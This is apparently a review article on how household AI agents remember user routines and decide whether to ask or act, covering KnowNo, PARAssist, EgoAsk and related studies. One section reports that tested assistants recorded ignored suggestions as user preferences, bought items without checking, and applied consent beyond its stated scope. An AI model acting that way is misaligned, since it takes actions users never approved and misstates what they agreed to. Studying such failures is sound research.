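The notes recorded where things went but not why. A week after the first recovery, across the ten homes, the three note-writing methods had 426 notes that placed an object where it had been during the illness. Most described this as true "always" or at a certain time of day, and none mentioned sickness. In eight further runs, Wang and Srivastava told the model that a resident was ill. It correctly predicted most of the new locations, but in seven of the runs a later update removed the illness from its notes.

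An indirect request may depend on that missing reason. If a user says "I've caught that cold again", a note that the glass is on the nightstand in the afternoon contains nothing about illness for the search to match. The sighting history doesn't contain the reason either, but it preserves the old locations and their dates. It takes little storage, less than 75 kilobytes a day.

MEMENTO's profile memory could have a similar problem, because it deletes the old knowledge node when the user changes a routine. Suppose the user has tea in bed while ill, and the agent treats this as a change to the afternoon tea routine. After the user recovers, the profile will still list the bedroom as the place for the teapot, and only Monday's full record will mention the living-room table.

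## Asking the user or acting on a guess

When a user who has had tea both in bed and in the living room says "I'm about to have tea", the agent may not be able to tell from memory where to bring the cup. It can act on the likelier routine, propose that routine and wait for confirmation, or ask an open question. MEMENTO's agents could only act, because they had no skill for asking the user questions. Several robot systems can now ask, but their developers tested them on single objects, staged chores and simple manipulation, not on remembered routines.

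### When a question is worth its cost

A simple rule is to ask when

p × C > q

where p is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, C is the cost of a wrong action and q is the cost of a question. Suppose that laying tea in the wrong room costs the user five minutes of waiting and explaining, and a question costs half a minute. The agent should then ask whenever p is above 10%. The numbers in this table are illustrative, with costs in minutes of the user's time.

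| Situation | p | C | p × C | q | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea on the first day after an illness | 40% | 5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | Ask |
| Tea a month later | 4% | 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Act |
| Laying out the user's tablets a month later | 4% | 600 | 24.0 | 0.5 | Ask |

The agent's confidence is the same in the last two rows, but a mistake with tablets could do real harm. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to human conversation and predicts that people who are uncertain will ask questions mainly when a mistake would have serious consequences.

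The rule assumes that the answer will settle the matter. If the agent would still be wrong with probability p′ after hearing the answer, asking is worthwhile only when (p − p′) × C > q. If the user replies "the usual place, please" and the agent doesn't know which place that is, it is as likely to be wrong as before, so the question was wasted. *CATWAY* (2026), which models a robot's choice between acting and asking, likewise requires the answer to reduce the expected cost of the decision by more than the cost of asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that a question can't be worth asking for information if no answer would change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the quality of its options.

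In the method described in *Value of Information* (2026), the agent estimates how much each possible question would improve its decision, subtracts a penalty for asking, and picks the question with the highest value. If no question has a positive value, it acts without asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) represents the uncertainty as several candidate profiles of the user's preferences, each with a probability. The language model receives these profiles and writes one question to tell them apart.

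The user can answer a proposal such as "Shall I lay tea in the living room?" with a yes or a no. Either answer settles the choice between two candidate routines, but if there are six, a no leaves five, and an open question may be quicker.

An agent can also reuse the user's answer. The robot system in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) asks only after checking its map and current view, then stores the answer as a standing preference so that it needn't ask again. A half-minute question that prevents a year of mistakes is worth far more than the simple rule implies. However, the agent may store a lasting preference when the user meant the answer only for that day.

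All of this depends on a reasonable estimate of p. An agent that mistakes common sense for the user's preference may be fully confident in its guess, so giving MEMENTO's agents a way to ask would not by itself have prevented such errors.

### How KnowNo turns scores into questions

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, dealt with overconfident planners by checking a model's scores against examples with known answers. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

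1. A language model writes up to four possible next steps, labeled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model picks a letter, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.
3. The software keeps every option that scores above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into sets of answers with a known reliability. The developer collects N example requests, labels the right option for each, and subtracts the model's score for that option from 1. A large result means the model had little confidence in the right option. For a target success rate of 1 − ε, the developer sorts the results from smallest to largest and sets q̂ to the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The robot then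 keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂.

With 400 examples and a target of 85%, q̂ is the 341st number. Suppose it is 0.80, so the threshold is 0.20. On the day after the illness, the model might give these scores:

| Option | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| A. Lay tea in the living room | 0.50 | Yes |
| B. Lay tea in the bedroom | 0.35 | Yes |
| C. Lay the breakfast table | 0.08 | No |
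| D. Bring a cold drink | 0.04 | No |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.03 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks. A month later the living room might score 0.90, and the robot would act without asking.

The right option scored at least 0.20 in about 85% of the examples, so it should also be among the options kept for about 85% of similar new requests. When it is kept, the robot either carries it out or offers it to the user. This works even if the model's scores are poor. A model that is often confidently wrong gives low scores to right answers, which lowers the threshold for keeping an option, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with, in tests with language models that are now at least three years old.

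The guarantee has conditions that a home may not meet. New requests must resemble the examples, the person must answer correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step. One household would take a long time to produce 400 labeled requests, and examples from other homes might not match its habits.

The guarantee is also an average over all requests. Suppose 80% of requests name the routine and the other 20% are indirect. If the robot succeeds on 95% of the requests that name the routine but only 45% of the indirect ones, its overall success rate is still 85%. To handle indirect requests reliably, a developer would have to calibrate on them separately. The threshold also doesn't depend on C, so the robot would need a stricter one for tablets than for tea.

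### Telling an unclear request from an impossible one

Asking what the user wants doesn't help if the robot can't do what they ask. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, extended KnowNo's approach to cover this case. Their robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A model compares the descriptions with the request, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If a single movement passes the threshold, the robot performs it. If several options pass, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to guide its arm and learns from the correction.

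One of Yuan and colleagues' example requests is to put a block in "my dominant-hand side hole", which refers indirectly to a fact about the user. When every predicted movement put the block in the right-hand hole, the model tended to choose that hole and ignore the chance that the user was left-handed. The researchers therefore had the model list the possible meanings of the request, with a probability for each, before scoring the movements. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning worked badly because it often made the model treat every request as ambiguous and ask almost every time. A household agent that remembered which hand the user writes with might not need to ask.

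Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from 2025, chose among the movements. Asking questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over a version without calibration, or about three more successes in 20 trials. The robot also needed less physical help when moving a cup. People intervened in 6% of steps, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in and 16% when disagreement among several copies of the control software triggered a request for help. However, each spoken question counted as only one step, which favored the robot that asked.

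### Questions that people can answer easily

A question can be efficient in theory and still be hard to answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, had a robot choose one visible attribute to ask about when several objects fit a request such as "bring me a drink". It first calculates how much each attribute would narrow the choice:

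IG(a) = H(C) − H(C | a)

H(C) is the uncertainty about which candidate the user wants, and H(C | a) is the average uncertainty left once the robot knows attribute a. For four equally likely cups, H(C) is 2 bits. If two are white and two are blue, the robot gains 1 bit by asking about color, because two candidates remain. If every cup has a different color, it gains the full 2 bits from the same question.

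When attributes tie, the robot uses a ranking based on a survey of 1,200 people. They looked at a picture of an object, closed it, and ranked the object's features by how memorable and useful they were. For cups, color came first and size last, so it is better to ask "The white one or the blue one?" than to ask which cup is slightly larger.

Terashima and colleagues tested this method, which combines information gain with a survey ranking, on university campus scenes using Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model. One question and answer identified the right object in 88.5% of cases, compared with 79.4% when the model wrote any question it liked and 73.7% when it chose an attribute itself. People also found the method's questions easiest to answer. The researchers didn't test information gain without the survey ranking, so it is unclear how much the ranking helped. They also selected scenes in which one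 well-chosen attribute was enough to identify the object.

The method works better for "my favorite cup" than for a routine, which has no color or shape. For the tea request, the agent could ask about the places and objects in the candidate routines instead. Asking "Living room or bedroom?" would distinguish the two routines in one step, and the user wouldn't have to remember what the agent called them.

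### PARAssist: proposing tasks from the user's history

Some requests are so vague that the agent must first work out which tasks the user could mean. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a robot that responds to a request such as "help me with the laundry" by proposing specific tasks. The robot observes which tasks the user does alone and which ones they ask it to do. The language model GPT-5.4 rates each of those tasks on 15 demands, including lifting, reaching overhead, bending and memory. A logistic regression model then learns from the past week's ratings which demands make this user want help.

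After a vague request, GPT-5.4 lists ten candidate tasks, using the user's actions over the last five minutes, activities over the last seven days and last five requests. Each candidate gets a relevance score for how well it fits the situation and a preference score for how likely this user is to want help with it. The robot multiplies the two:

overall score = relevance × preference

A user might often ask for help with high shelves but pick things up from the floor without help. With invented numbers, moving a shirt from the top of the dryer might score 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and picking up a sock 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The robot would propose moving the shirt, even though the sock is more relevant to the laundry, because multiplying the scores means a candidate needs a reasonable score on both relevance and the user's preferences.

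Aliasghari and Nejat tested three staged users, who wanted help with reaching high, bending or heavy lifting. Each user made the same laundry request ten times. The researchers counted a trial as successful if at least one of the robot's top two suggestions involved the type of action the user wanted help with and helped to start the washer.

| GPT-5.4 setting | Reaching high | Bending | Heavy lifting | Time to generate candidates |
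|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reasoning | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 56–76 seconds |
| Less reasoning | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 20–24 seconds |

Even the faster setting is slow for someone waiting beside a washer, and under the simple rule this delay counts against asking.

With the preference score removed from the system, neither of the top two suggestions involved the right demand in 7 of 10 reaching trials and 6 of 10 lifting trials. With either the relevance score or the user's history removed, the first suggestion did nothing to start the washer in 4 of 10 reaching trials. Both scores were therefore useful, at least in these scenes. But the trials repeated three short stories, each with a deliberately clear pattern, and the research team judged which suggestions were reasonable. In a demonstration on a real robot, a team member played a university receptionist. The system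 has not yet had a user study, so nobody has checked its proposals against what independent users meant.

PARAssist's preference score is about which jobs a person wants to hand over, not how they like them done. It could help an agent interpret "I'm about to have tea" as a request to fetch the teapot from a high shelf, but the agent would still need a stored routine to know where to put the teapot.

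### EgoAsk: asking before the knowledge is needed

An agent can also ask in advance, while the user is handling an object. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), the user wears smart glasses that share their view with a household robot. When the user picks up a cup, the system looks up chores that involve cups and has GPT-5, a 2025 model, work out what personal knowledge would affect them. The model checks whether each piece of knowledge is worth asking about by imagining two possible answers and explaining how each would change what the robot does.

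The system skips information it already has. It scores each missing item of information from 0 to 2, separately for relevance to the current activity and for later usefulness, then multiplies the two scores and asks about the item with the highest product. If the user is drinking, it might ask, "What do you usually drink from this cup?" It stores the answer in a graph of users, objects and facts.

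These answers could make later indirect references easier to resolve. A user who says "This is my cup; I use it for coffee every morning" tells the robot who owns the cup and when they use it. A later remark about morning coffee would then share words with the stored record, which might not be the case if the robot had stored only "my cup".

Hu and colleagues had 18 people tidy objects in a simulated home while teaching the system in three ways. Participants rated the burden of each way from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest).

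| Burden | User decided what to teach | Robot asked after tidying | Robot asked during tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needed to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall the situation | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

Questions from the robot clearly made it easier for people to decide what to teach it. One participant said they would hardly have mentioned an object's use or usual place without a prompt. Questions during tidying saved people from thinking back, but may have interrupted them more. The overall difference in interruption was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). Eleven of the 18 participants liked questions during tidying best.

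The study did not test whether the robot used the answers correctly later. One participant complained that the robot said "Okay, I've remembered it" without saying what it had remembered. A reply such as "I'll use this cup for your morning coffee" would let the user correct a mistake before it became a stored preference.

### Preferences the user never confirmed

An agent that asks too little may start treating its own ideas as the user's. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested this with text assistants that can book, buy and send things. In one scenario, the assistant suggested choosing audiobooks narrated by their authors, and the user ignored the suggestion and asked, "When does my passport expire?" The memory system LangMem recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks". When the user later wanted another audiobook,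 all four models tested bought the author-narrated version without checking.

The test has 160 scenarios, each in several versions. In one version the user accepts the assistant's proposal, and in another they ignore it and change the subject. Weeks or months later, the assistant gets the same request in both. It should act in the first case and ask in the second, and it scores a point only if it gets both right. An assistant that chose by coin flip would score 25% on average. Across four 2026 models and six memory conditions, the best score was 23%.

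More memory often led agents to carry out more of the proposals that users had ignored. Qwen3.8-Flash carried out 26% of ignored proposals with Mem0's memories alone and 53% when the text of the assistant's old proposals was added. When two complete personal agents saved ignored proposals to memory, they recorded 86–100% of them as confirmed information or facts about the user.

Similarity search caused some of the failures. A-Mem had stored enough information to tell accepted proposals from ignored ones in 94% of pairs, but never retrieved it. A short acceptance such as "Perfect, make that the default going forward" doesn't mention the topic, so the search has little to match with a later request.

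Models also applied preferences that users had accepted more broadly than the users had agreed to. One user agreed to video "for calls with Leah only", but three of the four models, when given the full conversation, also set up a video call with someone else. A household agent could make the same mistake by bringing tea in bed to a healthy user who had agreed to it only for days when they were ill.

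Chen and colleagues reduced these errors by keeping a separate list of who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applied and which part of the conversation supported that. The software checked the list before taking any action with real consequences. With the full conversation available, the score rose from 6% to 56% for DeepSeek-Flash and from 13% to 49% for Qwen3.8-Flash.

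Users often signal agreement less clearly in practice than in these scenarios. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, users accepted 41.3% of assistants' proposals only implicitly and did not respond at all to another 24.3%. This problem doesn't arise in MEMENTO, because its users state every preference themselves, but it becomes serious once an agent learns from its own guesses. If an agent brings the wrong cup and the user drinks from it without comment, the agent shouldn't record that cup as a favorite.

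### How people respond when a robot confirms or just acts

Zhang and colleagues, who gave the example of "It's dark in here", also tested how people feel about a robot's replies to indirect requests. Thirty-two people worked with a robot running GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For half of them, the robot always confirmed what it was about to do, and for the other half it simply acted. Within each half, it interpreted requests correctly for some people and made plausible mistakes for the rest. Everyone stocked a pretend grocery shelf and prepared a pretend injection for a critically ill patient. A second robot made some of the indirect requests, so that every participant saw how the first one handled them.

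Correct interpretation was the only factor clearly linked to people's sense that they and the robot understood each other. Confirmation didn't reliably improve that sense, and people reported putting in more effort when the robot confirmed. The evidence on effort is shaky, though. Several estimates have the same standard error of 0.002, hundreds of times smaller than the others, which often means that a model has not fitted properly.

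In the interviews, people found the robot's confirmations tiresome when it had understood an obvious request to stock a shelf, and one participant "just wanted to press a skip button". In the medical task, people welcomed the same behavior as a sign of care. These reactions fit the simple rule, since a higher C justifies more questions. They also suggest that when an agent is fairly sure, it should usually lay the tea without comment and leave the user an easy way to stop it.

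In the grocery task, users tolerated mistakes the robot made by acting without confirmation if they could correct them quickly, but they resented repeated ones. Some people whose robot never confirmed did the checking themselves. One participant in the medical task asked the robot which box held the 30 grams of powder before telling it what to fetch.
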